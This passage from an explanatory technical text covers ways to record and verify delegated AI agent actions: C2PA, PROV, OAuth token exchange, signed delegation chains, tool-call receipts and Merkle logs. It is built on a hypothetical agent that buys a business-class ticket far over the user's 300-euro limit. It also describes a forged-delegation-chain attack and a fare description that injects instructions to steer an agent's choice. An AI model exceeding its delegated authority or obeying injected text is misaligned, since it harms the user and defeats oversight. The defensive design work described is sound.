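
Ana never doubted the first two answers. The manifest on B's trip summary would help more, because it contains hashes of A's message and the fare list. But B's software wrote that manifest after the purchase and selected which inputs to include.

C2PA (2025) argues that even if a file's history has gaps, people can still trust the file if they trust its latest signer. That is reasonable for a plane ticket, since C's signature is enough to board whatever happened earlier. But in a dispute about delegation, the missing step may be the one that matters.

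### Why manifests fit actions poorly

C2PA's specification defines an action as something a person or program does to a file or data stream. Much of an agent's work doesn't fit that definition. Wee describes a workplace assistant that reads an inbox, drafts a reply, schedules a meeting and updates a task tracker without anyone approving each step. The draft could carry a manifest, but the meeting is an entry in a calendar system, and reading the inbox produces nothing that could carry one. Neither does a booking attempt that C's system rejects.

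Ingredients record what went into a file, not who had the right to order it. If B lists A's message as an input, the manifest shows that B's software had a message with that hash. It doesn't establish that A's agent could spend Ana's money, or that B's agent had to obey the 300-euro limit. It may not even establish that A wrote the message, because prompts usually have no manifest of their own. A validator reports the origin of such an input as unknown and continues.

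Another problem is that the signer in C2PA is whoever holds the key, which here is company B, through its booking software, rather than Ana, the principal. An identity assertion could add Ana's name, but only if she used her own credential to sign a statement about this particular file. She would have to be present when the agent finished its work, which people delegate partly to avoid.

C2PA recommends creating a manifest at significant moments, such as when a program creates or exports a file, and otherwise "as infrequently as possible". Each manifest needs a signature and sometimes a request to an online service, and a file with fewer manifests is easier to check.

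An agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute would need 1,200 manifests an hour, one for each call. At 50 kilobytes each, which is within the range Goedecke gives for images, they would take up 60 megabytes. The event records that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested would take up about 0.6 megabytes for the same hour. A manifest for a tool call could be much smaller than one for a photograph because it needs no preview image, but the software would still have to sign all 1,200.

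### PROV and C2PA compared

| | PROV | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Any things, activities and responsible parties | A file, the actions on it and the material that went into it |
| Delegation | A link from delegate to responsible party, with no standard limits or expiry | No equivalent |
| Integrity | No signatures of its own | Hashes and a signature, which reveal changes to the covered parts |
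| Identity | Names that the recorder chooses, without proof | A certificate for the signer; people and organisations through an added identity assertion |
| Means of exchange | A separate record, in PROV-N, RDF or another format | Inside the file, beside it or in an online repository |
| Adoption | W3C standard since 2013; research tools for agents such as Flowcept and SPEAR | More than 500 coalition members; cameras, Adobe's software, image generators and Microsoft 365 |

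C2PA does better in the adoption row, although a company can belong to the coalition without its products attaching or preserving manifests. Its users also adopted it to label media, and no comparable group of companies uses it to account for purchases or emails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using manifests in addition to logs, watermarks and contractual guarantees.

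### Signing a PROV record with C2PA

C2PA has no vocabulary for describing Ana's purchase, so B could write a PROV record of trip-81 and attach it to the trip summary's manifest. C2PA would then protect the record, which PROV can't do on its own. C2PA lets any organisation define its own assertions, under a label that begins with its internet domain. The list in B's manifest might then look like this.

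```
created:  binding to the file       hash 3fd0...
          actions                   hash 88c2...
          com.agency-b.provenance   hash b41e...
```

The third assertion could contain the whole PROV record. B's signature would then protect it, and everyone with the PDF would have a copy. The manifest would also preserve the exact text that B signed, so reordered statements wouldn't be a problem.

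Alternatively, B could keep the record online and put its address and hash in the manifest. Nobody could then change the record unnoticed, though B could still delete it. Validators don't fetch linked data during their normal checks, so Ana's software would have to retrieve the record and compare the hash separately. Version 2.3 of the specification also allows a link without a hash, for data that may change. That might suit a page of current refund rules, but linking to the record this way would let B rewrite the evidence after signing.

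The online copy with a hash seems the best choice for Ana's case. People forward trip summaries to hotels and employers, and an embedded record would expose her conditions and B's fare searches to those recipients. B could restrict who may read an online copy, as long as it is required to keep the copy and show it to Ana.

For actions that leave no file, B could save the task's PROV record as a text file and sign it. The manifest could sit inside the text file or in a separate file next to it. One signature could then cover hundreds of tool calls, in keeping with C2PA's advice to sign sparingly. But B could alter any entry until it signs the file. Signing every few minutes would leave less time for changes but require more manifests.

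Even a signed PROV record would leave Ana with several problems. An ordinary C2PA validator would confirm that nobody had changed the record, but it wouldn't interpret the contents. A PROV validator would still accept a 300-euro limit next to a 1,140-euro purchase. Companies would have to agree on a common label for the assertion and on terms for limits, expiry and approval, and someone would have to write software to compare them.

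B's signature establishes that B made the statements in the record, but not that they are true. Suppose the record states that B's agent acted for A's agent, which acted for Ana. The signed record would look the same if A had never sent the job, or if B had left out a step. Evidence that Ana granted the authority has to come from Ana or company A, in a form that B can't produce alone.

### Proposals for agents

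Several groups want to extend content credentials in this direction. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose a text format for web pages that agents read. It would record where a text came from, what it was derived from, and which of four levels of human supervision it had received. They worry mainly about a loop in which agents write pages based on other agents' pages, with less and less connection to anything a person has checked.

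This would mostly improve the record of an agent's inputs. If B's agent chose a hotel because of a review, an investigator could see whether a person had supervised the review. Bandara and colleagues also want agents to declare, in each request to a website, who they are, whom they represent and what they intend. C would then at least receive Ana's name or a label for her, but a declaration by B's agent does not prove that she sent it.

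In May, Digimarc (2026), which sells watermarking and authentication technology, announced a C2PA-based server for agents. Agents can call it through the Model Context Protocol to sign files, check them, and log and retrieve their histories. By the company's account, the server issues a signature only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the timing of the request meet set criteria. It can also add a watermark in case a later program removes the manifest. The company launched it with a small group of early partners.

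In June, Digimarc (2026) announced connections to LangChain, Salesforce's Agentforce, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and two other platforms for building agents. It also described a "Lineage Vault", which it calls an unchangeable record of each file's origin and custody. These are the vendor's own descriptions, and neither announcement includes test results.

Refusing to sign for an unrecognised agent would add an earlier check to C2PA, whose own checks mostly happen after signing. Digimarc also promises to bind each output to its "authorization context", but doesn't say whether that includes the user's permission or only the agent's right to use the signing service. In Ana's case, B's agent could have the right to use the service and still have no authority to buy business class. If the agent has to call the server itself, any action it doesn't submit goes unsigned.

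CAWG, the group that wrote the identity assertion, is interested in agents as well. DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG*, from the time of version 1.1 of the group's specifications, mentions that its co-chair Scott Perry was bringing agents' identity into the group's scope. (DIF is the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts the group.)

In a longer article, DIF gives the example of a music producer who hands post-production to an agent, which assigns harmonies to one agent and mastering to another. DIF argues that C2PA can describe tools because they behave predictably, whereas agents make choices and delegate work, so a record must include every delegation and the version of every agent. Predictability doesn't fully separate tools from agents, since C2PA already covers image generators, which are also unpredictable. Delegation is a stronger reason for a new design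 than unpredictability. According to the article, CAWG is developing identifiers that would survive each hand-over and let someone trace the chain of authorization.

The group is also working on "identity hooks", which let a signing program attest that a creator was logged in while making a file, so that the creator can attach a name later. Company A might use something similar to show that Ana was logged in when she typed her request, though a login doesn't show what she permitted.

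Eric Scouten, CAWG's other co-chair, wants such evidence to last, so that someone who finds a song in 2040 can still tell who made it. He considers AI systems "especially shaky" on this point. DIF contrasts this lasting evidence with access tokens, which only have to work when they are used.

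## Proving who delegated to whom: tokens and signed chains

Agents often receive their authority as access tokens, so we can look to the token for evidence that Ana authorized the purchase. Many of these tokens follow OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow or refuse an app access to your calendar. If you allow it, an authorization server issues the app a token, which the app presents to the calendar service.

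That arrangement has one user and one app. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), usually called RFC 8693, extends it to services that call other services on a user's behalf.

### Exchanging one token for another

In a token exchange, a program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the party it is acting for. It can add an actor token, which represents the party that will act. If the tokens sent are valid and the server's policy allows the request, the server issues a new token for the next service, sometimes with fewer permissions.

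Suppose companies A and B and airline C all accept the same authorization server. Ana logs in and allows A's agent to book flights, and the server issues a token with Ana as the subject and A's agent as the actor. A's agent passes this token to B's agent along with the job. B's agent presents it to the server as the subject token, adds its own actor token, and asks for a token that C will accept. A simplified version of the new token would look like this:

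```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://airline-c.example",
  "exp": "15:00",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "book_flight",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

The "aud" field identifies the service that should accept the token, and the first "sub" field identifies Ana. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, B's agent, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the previous actor. The nesting gives the order of the hand-overs, which PROV's separate actedOnBehalfOf links may not give.

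The token doesn't include Ana's three conditions. Its scope is a list of words that each service defines for itself, so "book_flight" could cover business class too. The nested fields can't hold these conditions either, because Jones and colleagues restrict them to information that identifies an actor. The token therefore can't show what A's agent allowed B's agent to do, or when.

### Delegation and impersonation

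The airline can see B's agent in this token because the server issued it for delegation, in which the actor keeps its own identity while representing the subject. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token contains the subject but no actor. The airline would then see only Ana and could not distinguish B's agent from her for any purpose the token covers.

With impersonation, C's log would show that Ana herself bought a non-refundable business-class ticket, so it would lack the evidence she needs. Other parts of the login system might record that an agent was involved, but the standard doesn't require them to.

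A program that sends only a subject token can't get a delegation token. Even if it also sends an actor token, the server's settings determine whether the new token includes the actor. An investigator therefore needs to know those settings before treating a missing actor as evidence that Ana acted alone.

### Why the nested field is weak evidence

Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only", and a service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. C may refuse B's agent, but under the standard it can't refuse the booking on the grounds that A's agent came earlier in the chain. Because the earlier names don't affect the decision, a mistake in them may go unnoticed until someone needs them in a dispute.

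The authorization server normally signs the finished token, and that one signature covers everything in it, including the names of earlier actors. The agents don't sign the individual steps, so the signature proves that the server issued the token, but not that A's agent agreed to involve B's agent. If A denied agreeing, B's only evidence would be the token the server signed.

The standard also doesn't closely link the tokens that go into an exchange to the one that comes out. An auditor with only C's token can't work back to the token A's agent passed on. If Ana withdraws her permission, tokens the server has already issued may keep working until they expire.

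### A chain that never happened

In February 2026, Chiradeep (2026) warned the IETF's OAuth working group that this design could produce a false chain. RFC 8693 doesn't require the authorization server to check that the subject token and the actor token belong to the same task. A compromised agent could therefore submit two genuine tokens from unrelated tasks. The server would validate both and issue a correctly signed token for a delegation that never happened.

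The standard has an optional field, "may_act", that specifies who may act for the subject. This helps only partly, because the field identifies an agent but not a task. An agent that Ana approved for one job could still appear in the chain for another.

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on an OAuth extension for AI agents, called the gap a structural blind spot but thought it impractical to list every agent in advance. An agent may not know which specialist it needs until it has started work. Dissanayaka suggested that the authorization server approve each new agent when it is needed, asking the user if necessary. The server would also address each token to the agent meant to exchange it, so a token addressed to a different agent wouldn't match.

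Chiradeep supported this idea but pointed out that every hand-over would need another request to the server, and that an outage would stop all delegation. Matching names can also fail when a company runs many copies of an agent, each with its own identifier.

Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services, who co-wrote the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, thought the standard needed more security guidance but perhaps not more mandatory rules. He considered each exchange a risk decision for the server that handles it. Chiradeep had cited a security flaw in a Microsoft login system as a precedent, and Lombardo traced that flaw to unsigned tokens and a missing check on whose data they covered.

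Chiradeep conceded that the comparison was weak, but said companies can't weigh a risk nobody has told them about and asked the group to at least name the attack. As far as Chiradeep knew, no mainstream authorization server checked whether a delegation chain was genuine. The warning is based on reading the standard, so it shows what a compliant server may accept but is not evidence that anyone has carried out the attack.

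### Signing each hand-over

Chiradeep and Lombardo agreed that the fix belongs in a separate document. Several drafts now propose fixes, which differ mainly in who signs what.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) makes the nested field more consistent. Each actor's entry must include the naming system its identifier belongs to, because two companies could each have an "agent-7". The entry should also include the actor's type, such as "ai_agent". In the draft's example, Alice lets an agent book a business trip, and the request passes from her employer's systems to a travel provider's. The final token identifies Alice, the agent and the provider's booking tool.

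This would make a chain that involves several companies easier to read. But the earlier actors still sign nothing, and McGuinness acknowledges that the history is only as reliable as the issuer of the current token. A companion draft, IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), is meant for companies that need independently signed evidence of earlier hand-overs.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers two kinds of profile. In the "declared" profiles, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In the "verified" profiles, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, and the token contains a running value that links the steps. An identifier stays the same for the whole task, so it could also serve as a trace identifier like trip-81.

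An actor joins the chain only when it uses its authority to call someone else, so C's booking tool would not appear merely because it received a token. The draft also has an optional receipt, which a recipient signs to confirm that it accepted responsibility for a step. If B's agent signed one, B could hardly deny having taken the job.

Lombardo had objected that a chain gives auditors a history but also discloses past dealings. For example, B may not want C to know which companies send B customers. Prasad and colleagues therefore let a company choose whether recipients see the whole chain, a selection, or only the current actor. With a verified profile that shows only the current actor, C would see only B's agent, and an auditor could check the rest of the chain later if someone had kept the signed proofs.

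*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the nested field and adds another, "delegation_chain", which holds a separate record for each hand-over. The record for the hand-over from A's agent to B's agent might look like this.

```
delegator:    A's agent
delegatee:    B's agent
time:         14:00:30
scope:        book_flight
policy:       economy, refundable, under 300 euros
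evidence:     consent record 5521
signatures:   authorization server, A's agent
```

This would settle most of the dispute over A's message. If A's agent signed all three conditions, B can't claim that A left out "refundable". The "evidence" line refers to Ana's original approval. The server can also pause a hand-over and ask Ana to approve it, for example when it involves an unfamiliar agent or another company's systems.

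The draft by Liu and colleagues requires only the server's signature and recommends the agent's, although they argue that having both prevents either party from inventing or denying a hand-over alone. The policy is also optional, so a compliant record could contain little more than two names, a time and the server's signature.

The signed fields also don't include a hash of the previous record. To show that two records belong to the same task, an auditor would have to rely on the reference to Ana's approval, if there is one, and on the server's signature over the whole token.

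### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

An agent that delegates many tasks in quick succession may not be able to wait for an authorization server each time. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes a similar design.

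In Niyikiza's version, an authorization server issues the first token, which contains the agent's public key and lists the tools it may call and the values it may use. The agent can then write and sign a token for the next agent. This second token grants the same or narrower permissions and includes a hash of the first. A service that receives both tokens can check them offline with the authorization server's public key.

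Macaroons, an older type of credential, also let their holders add restrictions. But Asor points out that anyone who can check a macaroon has the secret key needed to make one. If C could check Ana's macaroon, C could also have forged it, so it would be poor evidence in a dispute with C. Public-key signatures avoid this problem.

### Checking Ana's price limit

Suppose Ana's approval produces a first token for A's agent with these limits.

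```
book_flight
    euros:       at most 300, with 300 itself excluded
    cabin:       exactly "economy"
    refundable:  exactly "yes"
expires:         15:00
```

A's agent now writes a token for B's agent. Niyikiza's rules require each limit to be at least as strict as the one before it. The results for the price are as follows.

| Limit in the second token | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under 250 euros | Yes | It is stricter than Ana's limit |
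| Under 300 euros | Yes | A hand-over may leave authority unchanged |
| 300 euros or less | No | It allows a price of exactly 300, which Ana excluded |
| No limit | No | It allows any price |
| Under 2,000 euros | No | It allows prices from 300 to 1,999 |

Suppose A's agent writes "under 300 euros" and copies the other two conditions. At 14:02, B's agent asks C to book the business-class fare for 1,140 euros. It sends both tokens and a signed proof containing the exact arguments of the call. C's system then makes these checks.

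1. The authorization server signed the first token.
2. A's agent signed the second token, which contains the correct hash of the first.
3. The second price limit is no looser than the first, since both exclude prices of 300 euros or more.
4. Neither token has expired.
5. B's agent signed the proof with the private key that belongs to the second token.
6. The requested price is under 300 euros.

The sixth check fails because 1,140 is more than 300, so C refuses the booking. The fourth check would also stop a booking at 15:30. A PROV validator would not detect either problem.

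This works only if C's tool takes the price as an argument. If the tool accepts only a fare code, Niyikiza's rules reject every call because a restricted argument is missing. If it accepts both, C has to check that the fare costs the stated amount. Otherwise, B's agent could write 290 euros next to the code for a 1,140-euro fare.

C also has to require the tokens. If B's agent can still buy through the agency's trade account, Ana's limit has no effect. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something the requester could not do directly. Niyikiza's solution is for the agent to act only under the token it received.

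A price limit on each ticket doesn't limit total spending. B's agent could book two flights for 290 euros each, and both calls would pass. A's agent could also give the same limit to several other agents. Asor's token format does not prevent this, and the check does not track earlier calls. Niyikiza requires services to record each signed proof if repeating a call could do harm, but this only stops someone from resending the same purchase. To sell Ana only one ticket, C would have to record that it had already used her permission.

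Checking tokens offline also makes them harder to withdraw. If Ana cancels at 14:01, her token can go on a published list of withdrawn tokens, but the copy of the list that C downloaded at 14:00 won't include it. Asor therefore recommends that the tokens agents use for the final action last only seconds or minutes.

These tokens are better at enforcing limits than at identifying people. Niyikiza deliberately omits the subject field and identifies each holder by a key. An auditor would see that one key passed authority to another, but would need other evidence to connect those keys to Ana and company A. Asor's tokens include a subject, but the verification steps specify whose key must sign the first token and give no such rule for later ones. A valid signature on the second token might therefore not show that A's agent had delegated anything.

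The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who signs | What they sign | What a later party can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Normally the authorization server | The finished token | That the server listed these actors |
| McGuinness | The current token's issuer | The finished token | That the issuer listed these actors, and which naming systems they belong to |
| Prasad and colleagues, declared | The authorization server | The token, with the part of the chain it discloses | That the server vouched for this part of the chain |
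| Prasad and colleagues, verified | The server and each actor | The token, and each actor's own step | That each actor took part, if the proofs survive |
| Liu and colleagues | The server and, preferably, the delegating agent | Each hand-over, with its limits if included | That the signers approved this hand-over |
| Niyikiza | The first issuer, then each holder | Permitted tools and values, and a hash of the parent token | That no hand-over widened the authority |
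| Asor | A trusted issuer for the first token; later signers unspecified | Permitted operations and limits, and a hash of the parent token | That no token in the chain is broader than its parent |

Niyikiza's tokens would have been most useful before the purchase, because they could have stopped it. If both parties signed them, Liu and colleagues' records would help more with Ana's complaint, because they identify the agents and can refer to what she approved. A company could use both, but would have to make sure their limits match.

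### Credentials that record consent

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to others, like a passport. W3C sets standards for them. MCP-I, a proposed identity layer for the Model Context Protocol, uses these credentials to record that a user has authorized an agent.

Two employees of Vouched, the company that developed MCP-I, demonstrated it in April, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). They used an online shop where any agent could browse but only an authorized one could check out. The agent searched for a hammer, but when it tried to buy one, the server refused and returned a link to a consent page, which showed the agent, the tool and the permissions requested. Once the presenter clicked "approve", the system created a delegation credential with those permissions and a time limit, and the next attempt succeeded.

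The presenters explained that ordinary MCP authorizes an agent's connection to a server, while MCP-I can require consent for individual tools. The agent should also sign every call, which would let the shop link each purchase to a particular agent and credential.

If C had used this system, Ana might have had a chance to stop the purchase. But C would have returned the link to B's agent, and the link would have reached Ana only if B and A had both passed it on. The consent page in the demonstration listed permissions but no price. The agent can also reuse the credential, so one approval could cover several purchases.

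A member of the W3C group also asked who maintains the audit log, and was told that whoever runs the server does. C would therefore hold the evidence in a dispute about its own tool, and could delete entries even if they were signed. The same member could find nothing in the specification about where agents should keep their keys. Another member noted that some examples used old cryptographic methods that should not go into production. W3C reports that Vouched has donated the specification to DIF, where a task force meets weekly to develop it.

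### What a valid chain cannot show

Suppose every signature is valid and B's agent buys a refundable economy ticket for 290 euros, but the flight leaves at five in the morning, stops twice and lands a hundred kilometres from the city. The agent has stayed within its authority, but anyone who understood what Ana wanted would have chosen a different flight. A valid chain can show that she permitted a purchase like this one, but not that the agent used that permission as she intended.

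The mistake may occur before the first token is issued. Ana makes her request in ordinary language, and a program must turn it into limits. If company A's software turned "under 300 euros" into a maximum of 3,000, each later system would enforce the wrong number. A consent page that displayed the exact limits would give Ana a chance to notice the error.

Prompt injection can also make an agent misuse authority it already has. Asor notes that narrowing prevents an injected instruction from giving an agent authority that its parent lacked. But a line hidden in a fare description could still make B's agent choose one airline's 290-euro ticket over a better one for 180 euros.

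Surapani and colleagues therefore want systems to check both the delegation chain and the history of the content behind each request. The chain determines what authority is available, and the content's history determines whether the text that prompted the action should be allowed to trigger the use of that authority. A fare description may influence which ticket the agent buys, but it should not be able to trigger a purchase. To apply this test, C would need to know what B's agent had read, and the tokens described here have no field for that.

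## Recording a tool call so that others can check it

Tokens can show what authority B's agent had when it bought Ana's ticket, but only a record of the call to C's booking tool can show how the agent used it. Ana may complain months later, and the record will help her only if B and C could not have rewritten it since.

### Telemetry

B's engineers probably already record the call as telemetry, the data a running program produces about its own work, to find faults and control costs. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for this data. The basic unit is a span, which records one operation's name, start time, end time and attributes. Each span can refer to the span that caused it, and all the spans from one job form a trace.

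*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes the project's shared names for AI operations, which include planning, invoking an agent and executing a tool. MCP calls have their own spans, one for the client and one for the server. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also defines a span for the model call that requests a tool, so a trace can record the model's request separately from the purchase. B's span for the purchase might look like this.

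```
name:        execute_tool book_flight
trace:       7c1f...e204
span:        91ab...33d0
parent:      4e07...a9c2   (B's agent working on A's task)
start, end:  14:02:00.000, 14:02:01.840
arguments:   off by default
result:      off by default
```

Prompts, arguments and replies often contain personal data, so a company has to turn on recording for them. With the default settings, this span would show that B's agent used the booking tool for about two seconds, but not what it bought.

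Trace Context, a W3C standard, connects spans from different systems. B's software adds a line to its request with a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of B's current span and some flags. C's server can put the same trace identifier in its own span and name B's span as the parent. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions use this method to link calls, which MCP's required fields do not do. But C may ignore the line. Anyone who has seen the trace identifier can also copy it, so a match suggests that two spans belong together but doesn't prove it.

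One of the flags indicates whether the caller may have recorded the trace. Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is fine for finding slow servers, but it could leave Ana with no record of her booking.

The AI conventions are still changing. According to Wang, they moved to their own repository in June 2026, carry the status "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Earlier, according to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.39 added the MCP conventions, and version 1.41 required the name of a tool's span to include the tool's name. A search of old traces for a current field name may therefore miss relevant calls.

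Companies also have to add recording to each agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time, and that OpenTelemetry is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing it. Some providers now supply the data themselves. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta that sends traces from its Claude platform to a customer's existing monitoring tools.

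Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that tracing tools of this kind assume that the operator is cooperative and can edit the logs, so a trace alone wouldn't settle a dispute about whether B had changed its copy.

### One call, two texts

If B and C each keep a hash of the arguments, they can later check whether they recorded the same ones. But a hash depends on every character, so if two programs write the same arguments differently, their hashes won't match.

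```
{"cabin":"business","euros":1140,"refundable":false}
{"refundable": false, "cabin": "business", "euros": 1140}
```

A booking system would treat these two lines as identical, but their hashes differ. If B stored the first and C the second, each might accuse the other of changing the record.

The usual solution is a canonical form, one agreed way to write the same data. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) removes spaces between fields, sorts the fields by name and writes each number in one fixed way. It turns the second line above into the first. SHA-256, a common hash function, then turns the result into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters.

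| Change to the arguments | Same hash after JCS? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Different spacing or order of fields | Yes | JCS removes the difference |
| 1140.0 instead of 1140 | Yes | JCS writes both as 1140 |
| "1140" in quotation marks | No | It is now text, not a number |
| An empty text instead of "null" | No | They are different values |
| "é" stored as one character instead of "e" plus an accent | No | JCS leaves the characters inside a text alone |

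The fourth row matters for XAIP, a draft receipt format for tool calls. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) requires the failure-type field to contain an empty string when a call succeeds. A verifier that fills in "null" instead will compute different bytes and reject a genuine receipt.

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), another draft, avoids some differences between programs by not allowing decimal fractions to be recorded as numbers. A price of 1,140.50 euros must be recorded as the text "1140.50". This prevents rounding, but "1140.5" would still give a different hash, so companies also have to agree on the number of decimal places.

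Mih also forbids programs from leaving out fields before hashing. Otherwise, B could drop "refundable" from the data it hashed, and the hash would match both a refundable ticket and a non-refundable one.

### Who signs the receipt?

A hash shows whether a record has changed, but a signature is needed to show who wrote it. A signed call receipt is evidence that a particular call took place, and which lies it can prevent depends on who signs it.

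| Signer | Lies it prevents | Lies it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| B, which makes the call | B can't later change or disown its account | B can invent a call or misreport C's reply |
| C, which runs the tool | B can't invent a receipt from C, and C can't disown its reply | C can misreport what B asked for |
| B and C, on the same record | Neither can invent or change the record alone | They can agree on a false record |
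| An independent recorder that carries the messages | B and C can't misreport what passed through it | The recorder can lie, and B can send calls by another route |

Suppose B says that its agent asked for economy and C's system substituted business class. A receipt with only C's signature wouldn't settle the dispute, because C could have written anything in the field for B's request. If B had signed the request before sending it, C could use the signed request to refute B's claim. C should also sign its reply, together with the hash of B's request, so that B can prove what it received. Even then, C could issue the ticket and withhold its signed reply, so B would have evidence only of its request.

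XAIP uses a different pair of signers. Its "Agent" is the program that calls the tool, and its "Caller" is whoever delegated the job. In Ana's case, B's agent signs as the "Agent" and A's agent signs as the "Caller", while the airline signs nothing.

```
agent:        B's agent
caller:       A's agent
tool:         book_flight
task:         hash of the arguments
result:       hash of the reply
success:      true
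duration:     1840 ms
failure:      (empty)
time:         14:02:01
signatures:   B's agent; A's agent, if it agrees
```

This design works with any tool, even if the tool's operator has never heard of XAIP. The disadvantage is that B's agent supplies every fact about the call. "Success" means only that the call met the agent's own criterion, so buying a business-class ticket could count as a success.

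To get the second signature, B's software sends the receipt's text to A's software, which signs it without revealing its private key. The text contains only hashes of the arguments and reply, so A's agent would sign without seeing the price unless B also sends the originals. xkumakichi therefore treats the second signature as A's acceptance that the record represents its delegation, not as evidence that A checked the result. If A refuses to sign, the receipt remains valid with one signature. The second signature adds little if the same company runs both agents.

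XAIP has verifiers look up each signer's current keys, not the keys in use at the time of the call. This protects against forgeries made with a stolen key that its owner has since replaced. But genuine receipts may fail verification if B changes its key and no longer publishes the old one, which would be a problem for a complaint that takes months.

Emirdag (2026) argues in *SCITT AI Agent Execution* that an independent party should keep the records. An independent keeper can stop B from changing a record after submitting it. But if the keeper receives reports only from B, it knows only what B chooses to write about the call. To detect a false report, it would have to relay the messages between B and C or receive separate reports from both.

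### Attempted and completed actions

Suppose the connection fails just after B's agent sends the booking request. C may have issued the ticket, or the request may never have arrived. The log entry "book_flight called" fits both cases, and an agent that assumes failure and tries again could buy two tickets.

Mih addresses this with the Agent Action Capsule, a record of one action and its outcome. Each Capsule that describes an outside effect assigns that effect one of five statuses.

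| Status | Meaning for the booking |
|---|---|
| Planned | B's agent intends to book but has sent nothing |
| Dispatched | It has sent the request and seen no result |
| Confirmed | It has received C's reply, and the Capsule contains a hash of it |
| Failed | C's system reported a failure |
| Reverted | Someone has since undone the booking |

A Capsule may have the status "confirmed" only if it contains a hash of the reply the agent received. A verifier must reject a "confirmed" Capsule that lacks this hash and treat the action as dispatched but unconfirmed. Nobody edits a Capsule after creating it, so when C's reply arrives, B's software writes a second Capsule that refers to the first. The history then shows how long the outcome was unknown.

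A separate field records how the writer learned of the effect. The strongest value means the recording software handled the action and observed the result directly. A weaker value means another program reported completion. An unknown value counts as no stronger than such a report.

Even a confirmed status shows only that B's software recorded certain bytes as the reply. If an attacker forged a reply saying "ticket issued", B's software would still record "confirmed", even if it was working correctly. If C signed its replies, a checker could detect this forgery, although C could still sign a false reply.

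Capsules can also refer to evidence from a second party, and Mih defines three grades for it. The lowest means only the initiator's evidence is present, the middle means the other party acknowledged receipt, and the highest means the other party signed the substance of the result. A verifier works out the grade from fields inside the Capsule without opening the evidence they refer to, so B could enter the hash of a nonexistent document and still get the highest grade at this stage. To detect this, Ana would need someone to obtain C's half and check its signature.

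The format's privacy rules would cause her another problem. Nobody can withdraw a Capsule once its hash is in a public log, so Mih bans user names, account names and similar identifiers. The ban covers hashed identifiers too, because someone with a customer list could easily guess the originals. The draft suggests using an encrypted identifier instead, or one that only a particular pair of parties uses. B would then have to keep the key or table that connects the identifier to Ana.

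The Capsule also contains at most a reference to the authority behind an action. In *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, Rampalli (2026) proposes two references, one to the authorization and one to the history of the agent's memory. These references could reveal that an agent made a permitted payment because of text from an untrusted tool reply, which a valid delegation chain would not show. Rampalli warns that the references alone prove nothing, so a verifier has to retrieve and check the material behind them.

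Action State Group, the company behind the Capsule, reports working verifiers in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, all of them its own early releases. Others have submitted competing drafts, such as *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), which starts from the observation that MCP and A2A don't specify how to make a record that its writer can't later disown.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Signatures prevent other people from changing B's records, but B can use its own key to sign a new version at any time. A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, makes this harder to hide.

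```
entry 1:  fare search          previous: none
entry 2:  booking, business    previous: hash of entry 1
entry 3:  summary to Ana       previous: hash of entry 2
```

If B changes "business" to "economy" in entry 2, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. B could then update the stored hashes in entry 3 and every later entry to make the chain consistent again. The chain therefore protects Ana only if someone outside B's control already has one of the later hashes. If A's agent had received the hash of entry 3 at 14:05, B could no longer rewrite the first three entries unnoticed.

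Checking a chain can take a lot of data. To show that an early entry belongs to a chain of one million entries, B would have to supply a value for every later entry, which could total 32 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes. The program hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, remains. Here is how Ana would check entry 3 in a log of eight, where "h12" is the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.

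```
h3    = hash of entry 3              Ana calculates this
h34   = hash of (h3, h4)             B supplies h4
h1234 = hash of (h12, h34)           B supplies h12
root  = hash of (h1234, h5678)       B supplies h5678
```

If her result matches a root she trusts, the entry was in the log when that root was calculated. The three hashes B supplies form an inclusion proof, and she can't read the other entries from them.

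Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a log of about one million needs 20 because 20 doublings give 1,048,576 entries. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes for a log of about one million entries and 672 bytes for a log of about two million.

Ana still needs a root that B can't replace, because a tree that B builds on its own computers and shows to nobody is as easy to rewrite as a hash chain.

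### Transparency logs

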